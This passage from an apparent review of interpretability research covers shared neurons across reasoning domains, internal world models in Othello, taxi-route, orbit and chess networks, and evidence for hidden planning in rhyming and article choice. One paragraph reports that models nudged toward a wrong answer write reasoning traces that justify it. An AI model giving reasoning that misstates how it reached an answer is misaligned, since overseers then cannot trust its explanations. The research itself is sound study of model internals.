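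For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Across six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, the overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. At those rates, two sets of 2,000 neurons would share about 460 neurons if the tasks were in the same domain and about 120 if they were in different domains. Random sets of that size would share about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

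To test whether the neurons mattered, the team used a form of ablation (disabling or disrupting part of a system). While a model worked on one task, they took the neurons identified on another task and replaced their activity with the activity from the altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not.

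| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

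The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy lost was not statistically significant in either direction (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146). The division is sharpest among the most influential neurons. When the researchers kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.05%, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them fell from 5.4 to 1.4.

Han and colleagues checked whether the tasks had grouped only because of their wording. They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that could do the language tasks but failed at reasoning. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. They also tried grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 is chance, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, compared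 with 0.78 for the grouping by neurons. The effect of domain on overlap remained under every control for wording, though it was much smaller with the control that compared whole sentences (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47).

The researchers compare their result to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. They think it is evidence about why brains have specialised parts. One theory is that specialisation saves energy, because only a few nerve cells need to be active for any one task. Nothing in a language model's training penalises it for active neurons, so saving energy cannot be why it specialises. They suggest that brains and language models both specialise because this reduces interference between computations. Predicting the end of a detective novel may take logic, a grasp of motives and knowledge of how bullets travel, all at once. Separate neurons would keep these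 computations from disrupting each other, and keep new learning in one from undoing old learning in another.

### How independent are the two cases?

Bats evolved flight without copying birds, but language models learned from text that people wrote. Although training is a different process from evolution, its material was not independent of the human brains the models are compared with.

The training text could have produced the division in more than one way. People tend to write sums near other sums, and descriptions of motives near other descriptions of people, so a network's neurons might specialize in kinds of text rather than kinds of reasoning. If the brain's divisions influence which things people write about together and which mistakes they make, the network's divisions would be partly copied from the brain's.

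The controls for wording make a crude version of this unlikely, but they apply only to the test questions, not to the training text. GPT-2 is evidence that training on human text is not enough to produce the finer division. But with 124 million weights, it may have been too small to learn either the reasoning or the subtler patterns in the text.

The comparison is also indirect, because Han and colleagues did not scan anyone's brain. They assigned tasks to domains from earlier research, and acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested against brain activity. The likeness they found is in which tasks share parts, and those parts may not go through the same steps as their counterparts in the brain. Two addition tasks, for example, both need some way of handling numbers, so almost any economical system would reuse the same parts for both.

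The result is good evidence that these models have specialised parts that affect their behaviour. It is a reason to take convergence seriously as an explanation, but establishing a general principle of intelligent systems would require evidence from systems that did not learn from us.

### Why several language models may count as one case

Much the same tasks overlapped in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between models. This agreement is less impressive than it would be among six separately evolved lineages, because the models come from four families, two of which supplied two models each, and all six are transformers that learned from human text.

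Language models can agree because they learned from the same text, without facing any shared demand. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared claims about the world's writing systems by models from four companies with the available data. The models overstated and understated the same features. The facts might explain agreement on correct answers, but they can't explain shared errors, which the study attributes to the web text that all the models had learned from.

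A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If every pair of *n* measurements has the same correlation *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent measurements. With six models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.7.

Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a method that splits each language's tendencies into a part it shares with its family and a part of its own. The paper's example tests whether a language's type of affix (such as the English ending "-ed") correlates with its type of adposition (such as "in"). The method fitted the data far better than one that treated every language as independent. The two features clearly went together across families, but the data could not settle whether they did within families, where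 the plausible range for the correlation ran from −0.67 to 0.98.

For language models, the same approach could estimate how much the two Qwen models, for example, resemble each other because one company made both, but it could not estimate the effect of human text in general. Every model in the sample learned from human text, so there are no models without that training to compare them with. Adding more models of the same kind would make researchers surer about the next such model, but it would not show why the models are alike.

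### Controls that would help

The most informative comparison would be with networks trained on data no person wrote, such as records of simulated objects or proofs generated by a simple program. If these networks also kept physical and formal reasoning apart, human text could not be the reason for their separation. Not finding the separation would be harder to interpret, because such data might not require as many kinds of reasoning at once.

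Researchers could also rearrange human text, training one network on text where sums appear mostly in stories about people's motives and another on text where they appear mostly in descriptions of falling and floating objects. If arithmetic gets its own neurons because of the demands of the task, it should have them in both networks. If the separation comes from the text, arithmetic should share neurons with whichever subject surrounded it. Repeating the test on networks that are not transformers would show whether the transformer design contributes.

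The obvious next step is to scan people while they do the same 46 tasks. Han and colleagues suggest using models to predict which brain network a new task will engage. Such predictions would be most persuasive if researchers published them before the scan and chose tasks where similarity of wording predicts a different network.

A natural way to test whether a model's talk about feelings is copied is to remove descriptions of feelings from its training text and see whether it still reports any. If it did, copying would be an unlikely explanation. A lack of reports would show much less, because a model that had never read about feelings might have no words for them. The experiment would also be difficult, since people mention what they feel in almost everything they write.

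## Do language models have world models?

Most of the debate about world models in language models goes back to a small network that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network only on lists of moves, then looked for a representation of the board inside it.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So the legal moves depend on the current state of the board, and a single move can change many squares. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of up to 60 squares, such as F5, D6, C3. The researchers did not give it the rules or any indication that C3 is next to C4.

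The model was trained on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random, so it had no human writing or strategy to copy. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on ordinary games, about a quarter of which begin with C5.

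The team then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A more complex probe's lowest error rate was 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The code for a black disc therefore reverses every turn, so no single linear probe can identify a disc's colour on every turn. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy reached 99.6%.

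### Why an edit is better evidence than a probe

Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a probe could be accurate even if the network does not represent the board. If Othello-GPT's activity only recorded the list of moves so far, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that list. The network might also represent the board without using it to choose moves. Recordings from crows and flies leave the same doubt, which is why moving the fly's goal signal with a laser was so informative.

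Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Othello-GPT. They adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Each legal move missing from the predictions counted as an error, as did each illegal move included in them. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it.

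The researchers also tested boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. Editing the network's internal state to represent these boards reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Such positions cannot have appeared in training, so memorized games would not explain why the network's output matched the edit.

Nanda and colleagues got the same result more simply by adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity, which left 0.10 errors per case. Because a linear probe can decode this simpler code but has little capacity to work out the rules of Othello, it is much less plausible that the probe is working them out itself.

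The network uses more than its internal representation of the board to predict moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes settled on the right moves in a layer before the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them without working out the whole board. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it combines several methods.

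### Three grades of map

People use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that it covers learned simulators, video generators and much else, and adopts a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. To judge the evidence, it is more useful to separate three grades:

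- A map is decodable if a probe can read it from the network's activity.
- It is causally used if changing it changes the network's outputs as a matching change in the world would.
- It is coherent if it also supports new routes, including after detours that take the network far from its training examples.

A causally used map satisfies the weak reading of "world model", and a coherent one comes close to the strong reading.

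Some widely cited evidence reaches only the first grade. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello task to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models learned similar features. This is good evidence that many networks learn to encode the board, but not that they all use it.

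### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the world models implicit in neural networks were coherent. They turned New York taxi journeys into sequences of an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north" or "south-east", and trained networks to predict the next turn. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks through the streets. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

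All of the networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

But counting legal moves can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

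They therefore compared longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. In symbols, for every sequence *s* that leads to state *q*, a network with the right map should satisfy

*L*ₘ(*s*) = *L*(*q*),

where *L*ₘ(*s*) is the set of continuations that the network accepts after *s*, and *L*(*q*) is the set that the real streets allow. In practice, they counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every step a probability above 1%. They also tested detours, by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it considered least likely.

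| Training routes | Location read correctly by a probe | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes without detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Even for the random-walk network, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network had an incoherent map and wasn't just making occasional mistakes.

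They got a more favourable result for the original Othello-GPT. It passed the same-continuations test 98% of the time, and almost all of its games stayed legal even when half of its moves were replaced. A second version, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games, scored 0% on the same test, and at most about 5% of its games stayed legal when 10% of its moves were replaced.

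The type of training data probably explains much of this. Expert moves and shortest routes through a city are only a narrow range of the possible moves and routes, so a network can predict them with shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Fewer shortcuts work for random play. Success on a task is better evidence of a map when there are few other ways to succeed, which is the same constraint argument that applies to convergence.

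### An accurate map inside a network that gets lost

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internals and found an accurate map of Manhattan. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. The network had also encoded the streets. At intersections not used to fit it, a probe predicted where legal turns would lead with 89.2% accuracy.

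To test whether the network used the map, the researchers gave it a position one turn from the destination. They then replaced its internal code for that intersection with the code for another intersection, also one turn from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would have reached the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without an edit, and it chose it in 8% of cases when the replacement was the code for a random intersection.

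The network's routes implied a strange map because it packs its codes for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activity, where they overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the code for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. That combination accounted for 0.1% of positions in ordinary journeys but 5.4% in the journeys used to draw the map. Detours also produce this combination, because they keep sending the taxi the wrong way.

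When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The network therefore fails partly because it loses track of its position, though the modest gain on detours suggests other causes too.

The result shows how hard it is to infer a mechanism from mistakes. A network would produce strange routes if its map were bad, or if its map were good but it lost track of its position. The same-continuations test could not distinguish these cases either. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test, and in every pair the network had placed both routes at the correct shared intersection.

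The original conclusion still holds for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position reliably at only 12.7% of intersections in one network and 17.1% in the other. The earlier probe scored 91% and 92%, but those figures were averages over journeys, so busy intersections probably counted for more.

These networks do have an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, and the random-walk network has one too. When the researchers fixed it to north, the taxi headed north. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations. A network can evidently navigate fairly well without a map by using a direction signal and some knowledge of common routes, much as a displaced bee might use remembered skylines to get home.

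### Predicting orbits without Newton

A network might also have a map that works for one task but not for related ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Once it could predict planets' future positions almost perfectly, they trained it a little further on a new task that depends on the same physics.

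By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. In a larger experiment, they used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions of the force's strength. The program found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

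*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring positions therefore started out unrelated, and the network never fully learned which positions were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to compute a force.

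Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain numbers, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What a network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. A network given 100 positions predicts as Kepler did, by fitting a curve and continuing it, and probes could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse from it almost perfectly. With only two positions, the network works more like Newton's physics, predicting from the force at each moment, and probes could read the gravitational force almost perfectly.

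Accurate predictions are therefore almost no evidence for Newton over Kepler, since both methods produce them. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions. It has a model of orbits, though it would be less useful for calculating forces. But this evidence reaches only the first grade because it comes from probes alone. Liu and colleagues did not edit the networks' representations of the ellipse or the force to see whether the predictions changed.

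#### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their transfer test to Othello. They trained networks on small datasets that gave each board an arbitrary label, then checked whether the networks treated different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. It tended to group boards by their legal moves.

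This does not show that the network lacked an internal model of the board. The taxi network groups intersections in the same way, and Beckmann and colleagues found that this limits its errors when it loses its place, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. Training on Othello also helped the transformer answer new questions about the board. It correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had started from scratch.

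### Chess against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard, calling a network sound only if it never makes an illegal move after any legal sequence. They trained 24 chess networks on random games or on games between strong players, then had an adversary play white against each. The adversary always chose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply.

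None of the networks was sound. Those trained on the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. A network that made independent errors at a rate of 0.1% would make at least one in about 7% of games with 70 replies. But the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games.

A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable, losing to the adversary only about 39% of the time. However, each test game had started with ten moves taken from the network's training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started from 60 random legal moves instead, the adversary won 86% of the time. The network had apparently looked reliable because its moves kept bringing games back to familiar positions.

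They also tested whether the board that a probe could decode affected the networks' moves. A second adversary chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. If the networks relied on that board, this should have caused many illegal moves, but it was often less effective than playing at random. Of the illegal moves that the network trained on 10 million random games made against this adversary, only 14% would have been legal on the decoded board, so errors in that board can't explain most of them.

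Balogh and Jelasity conclude that decoded boards play no causal role in most of their networks. This may be too strong, because their probes read only the last layer, where the choice of move is largely fixed. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing Othello-GPT from its middle layers onwards. The chess networks could likewise use a board in their middle layers and keep only a trace of it in the last. Editing the middle layers would test this.

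### What each study supports

| Network | Highest grade supported | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | Coherent, for legal play | Edits by Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues; detours by Vafa and colleagues |
| Othello-GPT, championship games | Causally used, at least in part | Edits by Li and colleagues; fails with detours |
| Seven language models on Othello | Decodable | Yuan and Søgaard |
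| Taxi network, random walks | Causally used | Edits by Beckmann and colleagues; partial success with detours |
| Taxi networks, shortest routes | None for most intersections | Beckmann and colleagues |
| Orbit network with binned positions | None for Newtonian forces | Vafa and colleagues |
| Orbit networks with plain numbers | Decodable | Liu and colleagues |
| Chess networks | Decodable | Balogh and Jelasity |

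### From small networks to general models

Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict a sequence can produce a map that the network uses. The map cannot have come from human text, since a program generated the games. But Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million examples of one small world with fixed rules, while a general language model learns about a vast range of subjects, some from only a few pages.

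Much human writing also resembles championship games more than random ones, because people describe the routes they would take and the moves worth making. A language model trained on it may therefore learn an incomplete world model. But text also contains street directories, the rules of chess and Newton's law, none of which the small networks saw, and a general model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. It is therefore as hard to generalise from the small networks' failures as from their successes, and claims about large models need to be tested on those models directly.

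Several recent experiments have found representations in language models that causally affect their answers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports tests on general language models, including Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model had to follow instructions that moved something through space. Copying in the internal state for a different position shifted the answers towards the path that would follow from that position. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers. Removing the most important spatial features cut accuracy by 14.5% on this task and 29% on questions about orientation, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

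Models that handle both images and text show something similar. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) identifies patterns of activity that mark where an object is in a picture. Adding the pattern for the opposite side reversed the models' answers about location in a median of 64.6% of cases, well above chance.

An edit's effect also depends on how researchers make it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a language model's internal estimates of a distribution's average lie along a curve. Moving the model's activity along the curve shifted its predictions roughly as intended, but moving it in a straight line produced predictions far from any sensible distribution. An edit may therefore fail because researchers changed the right internal state in the wrong way.

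These results put general models at the second grade for some spatial and numerical information. The evidence on coherence is older and less favourable. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time, and the most consistent of the eight did so 53% of the time. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

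The 2025 orbit study included a small test of three later models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most predictions were poor. However, the prompt called the force values only "outcomes", so a model that had learned Newton's law could still fail by not identifying them as forces.

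A general model might also build a suitable representation and then not use it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, which found that language models can form new representations from the text they are given but sometimes fail to use them when a task requires it. A wrong answer from such a model, like the taxi network's wrong turns, would not show that the model lacked the representation.

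## Do language models plan?

A language model can plan by writing out a reasoning trace before it answers. The trace becomes part of the text the model uses to choose later words. The model might also plan without writing anything, if activity inside the network represents a later word and influences the words before it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call written plans explicit and hidden ones implicit. Anyone can check an explicit plan step by step, but finding an implicit one takes interventions like those on Othello-GPT.

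### Plans written out in words

From 2023 onwards, several studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning puzzles. Some critics also argued that the models never would, because a model uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the problem, and so could not be reasoning in any principled way. That argument is weaker for a model that writes a reasoning trace, because it can use more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens.

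The test results have changed too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new puzzles of eight kinds from a planning competition. Each puzzle lists some objects, the allowed actions, a starting state and a goal, such as getting a package from Paris to London by truck. A separate program checked every plan. They also replaced all the names with random strings, so a model could not rely on knowing what trucks do.

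| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. On PlanBench, an easier set of puzzles often used to test language models, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% without help from planning software. The claim that language models cannot plan is now largely outdated, at least for written plans.

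Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces show that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the random names, so it may have remembered how to solve them. But it never recognised the other four, and the random names reduced the number of those it solved by only seven. Memory of familiar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

It is less clear that the model compares courses of action, which the strong reading of planning requires. In puzzles about stacking blocks, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. That method works for any arrangement, so it requires little comparison between options.

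A trace also doesn't always record how the model reached its answer. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes reasoning that leads to that answer. Maar and colleagues treat this as a sign of hidden planning, since the answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model wrote the answer down. This probably doesn't happen in the long puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces when the names were random, which would be odd if it had settled on a plan beforehand.

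### What counts as a hidden plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for hidden planning:

- **Forward planning:** an internal state causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later on.
- **Backward planning:** the same state also shapes the words leading up to it, so that it fits when it comes.

Being able to read a future word from a network's activity meets neither condition. A probe could predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in twos takes no planning.

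Forward planning can also occur without backward planning. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the representation meets the condition for forward planning. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" has not shaped the words before it. The weak reading of planning requires a later outcome to influence a present choice, so evidence for it has to include backward planning.

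### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

A model could do this by improvising, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end. To find out whether Haiku improvised, the researchers used an additional network to break its activity into features, patterns that ideally each respond to one concept. At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

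The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit." The line changed well before its last word, because "like a" suits a rabbit but not a habit. They also added a feature for "green", which rhymes with neither word, and after a line about the moon's gentle light, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 poems, adding a feature for an unrelated word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

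This is evidence of both forward and backward planning, and it meets the weak reading. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed them in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan. Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers have had to look for the same mechanism in other models.

### A plan for the next rhyme or a memory of the last one

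Maar and colleagues tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a simpler method. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they computed

**s** = 1.5(**m**₂ − **m**₁),

where **m**₁ is the model's average activity at the end of lines with the original rhyme and **m**₂ is its average at the end of lines with the new one. They added **s** at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line and let the model write the second. In most models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally managed to rhyme at all.

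In every model, steering worked at the last word of the first line, which is also the word that sets the rhyme. If the line ends in "wing" and researchers make the activity there resemble that for "night", the model may continue as if the line had ended in "night". It would then rhyme with "night" even if it didn't choose a rhyming word until it had to produce one. Like the learned values in Lind's associative model of the ravens, the altered state could drive a later choice without representing anything in the future.

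Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the words before the rhyme prepared for it. They removed the last word from second lines that a model had written and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. If the rhyme had not influenced the rest of the line, the model should have restored the rhyme only by chance, but all 23 models did better than that. Steered lines predicted the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines predicted the original one. For example, steering changed Gemma2 9B's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" easy to guess.

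This is backward planning, but it may start only shortly before the rhyme. A model that began planning the rhyme two words before the end of the line could still choose "golden" to prepare for "light". In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads (parts of the model that copy information between positions) accounted for most of the steering effect in the four couplets that the researchers analysed. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually made a significant difference only towards the end of the second.

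The researchers also steered the models between "night" and "light". These words rhyme, so remembering the required sound could not explain a preference for one of them. Steering changed the chance of getting the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The larger model may therefore plan particular words as well as sounds. However, the test used only a handful of opening lines, and steering may have carried over some of their subject matter.

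### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen examined how Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights write couplets. In the larger ones, they found a process much closer to improvisation. The model starts the second line with little planning. Features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry later become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Information about the rhyme then moves into the second line and influences its last word.

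Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its usual rhyming rate of about 60%. The intermediate words changed as well. To test whether these changes helped, they gave each model two versions of the unfinished second line, one written normally and one written under steering, and steered it towards the new rhyme in both cases. Each model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either version, so the altered words had not made the new rhyme any more likely than the original ones had.

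This appears to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models and found backward planning. Both results could be right if these models prepare for their rhymes a little but do not depend on doing so. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in view, whereas Maar and colleagues removed it. A model with access to the first line may find a suitable rhyme after almost any lead-up, which would hide a small amount of preparation. Without the first line, even a slight hint in the lead-up can improve the guess at the rhyme.

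In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen also found features that seem to plan short phrases. One promotes "night" before the model writes "in the night". When they activated such features while models continued children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading to the word the feature promotes.

### Where the rhyme is stored and where it is used

If a model plans a rhyme before starting the second line, the line break is a likely place to find the plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked there in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from activity at the line break than from activity at the next token. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency.

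Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They then copied activity at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. In a successful case, the model continued, "and hoped that someone would appear." The table gives results from patching every layer at that position.

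| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect of patching the line break peaked at 0.63 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because they used only five pairs of opening lines. Patching the last word was highly effective until about layer 30, after which its effect fell sharply and the effect of patching the line break rose. Five attention heads accounted for most of this shift, and the three that Ma and Rui describe in most detail attended almost entirely to the last word.

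In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the line break therefore contains information about the rhyme, but the models hardly use the information at that position. It may have accumulated there simply because the line break attends to the word before it. Anyone using only probes would have concluded that all three large models were planning at the line break.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the handoff might only move a record of the first line's sound to a more convenient place. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the line break, the model could still plan its rhymes well using the first line's last word. It did badly only when they blocked both positions.

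### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A simpler task gives clearer evidence of backward planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant". It has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", the more common article. Larger models did better, and the one with 14 billion weights gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for words such as "accountant" were active before the models produced the article. When the researchers switched these features off, the models did worse when "an" was needed. When they made the features five times as strong in cases a model had got wrong, its answers improved greatly. Neither change had much effect when the noun took "a", presumably because a model needs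 no plan to choose its default.

The feature for "accountant" favours the token "an" partly through other features that select the article, not only directly. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened it while holding all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker than when those features could change. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this explanation is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. Smaller models could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog".

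Maar and colleagues got a compatible result using questions whose answers were nouns such as "elephant" or "whale". In all 23 models, steering towards the other noun also shifted the choice of article. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in the right direction, whereas Hanna and Ameisen checked whether each model chose correctly without steering. A model with a weak tendency to plan could pass the first test and fail the second. Hanna and Ameisen did find planning features in some of the models that performed poorly.

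There is therefore good evidence that language models can plan a word or two ahead, and even that short range counts as planning on the weak reading.

### How far the three studies disagree

| Study | Models | Method | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from four families | Steering | Found in couplets and in the choice of article |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 family | Changing individual features | Found in the choice of article; little in couplets |
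| Ma and Rui | 14 models from three families | Probes and patching | Not tested |

The studies largely agree on the facts. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma3 27B but not in the Qwen or Llama models. Steering there also worked in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Since Gemma2 9B is much smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, size alone cannot explain which models use the line break.

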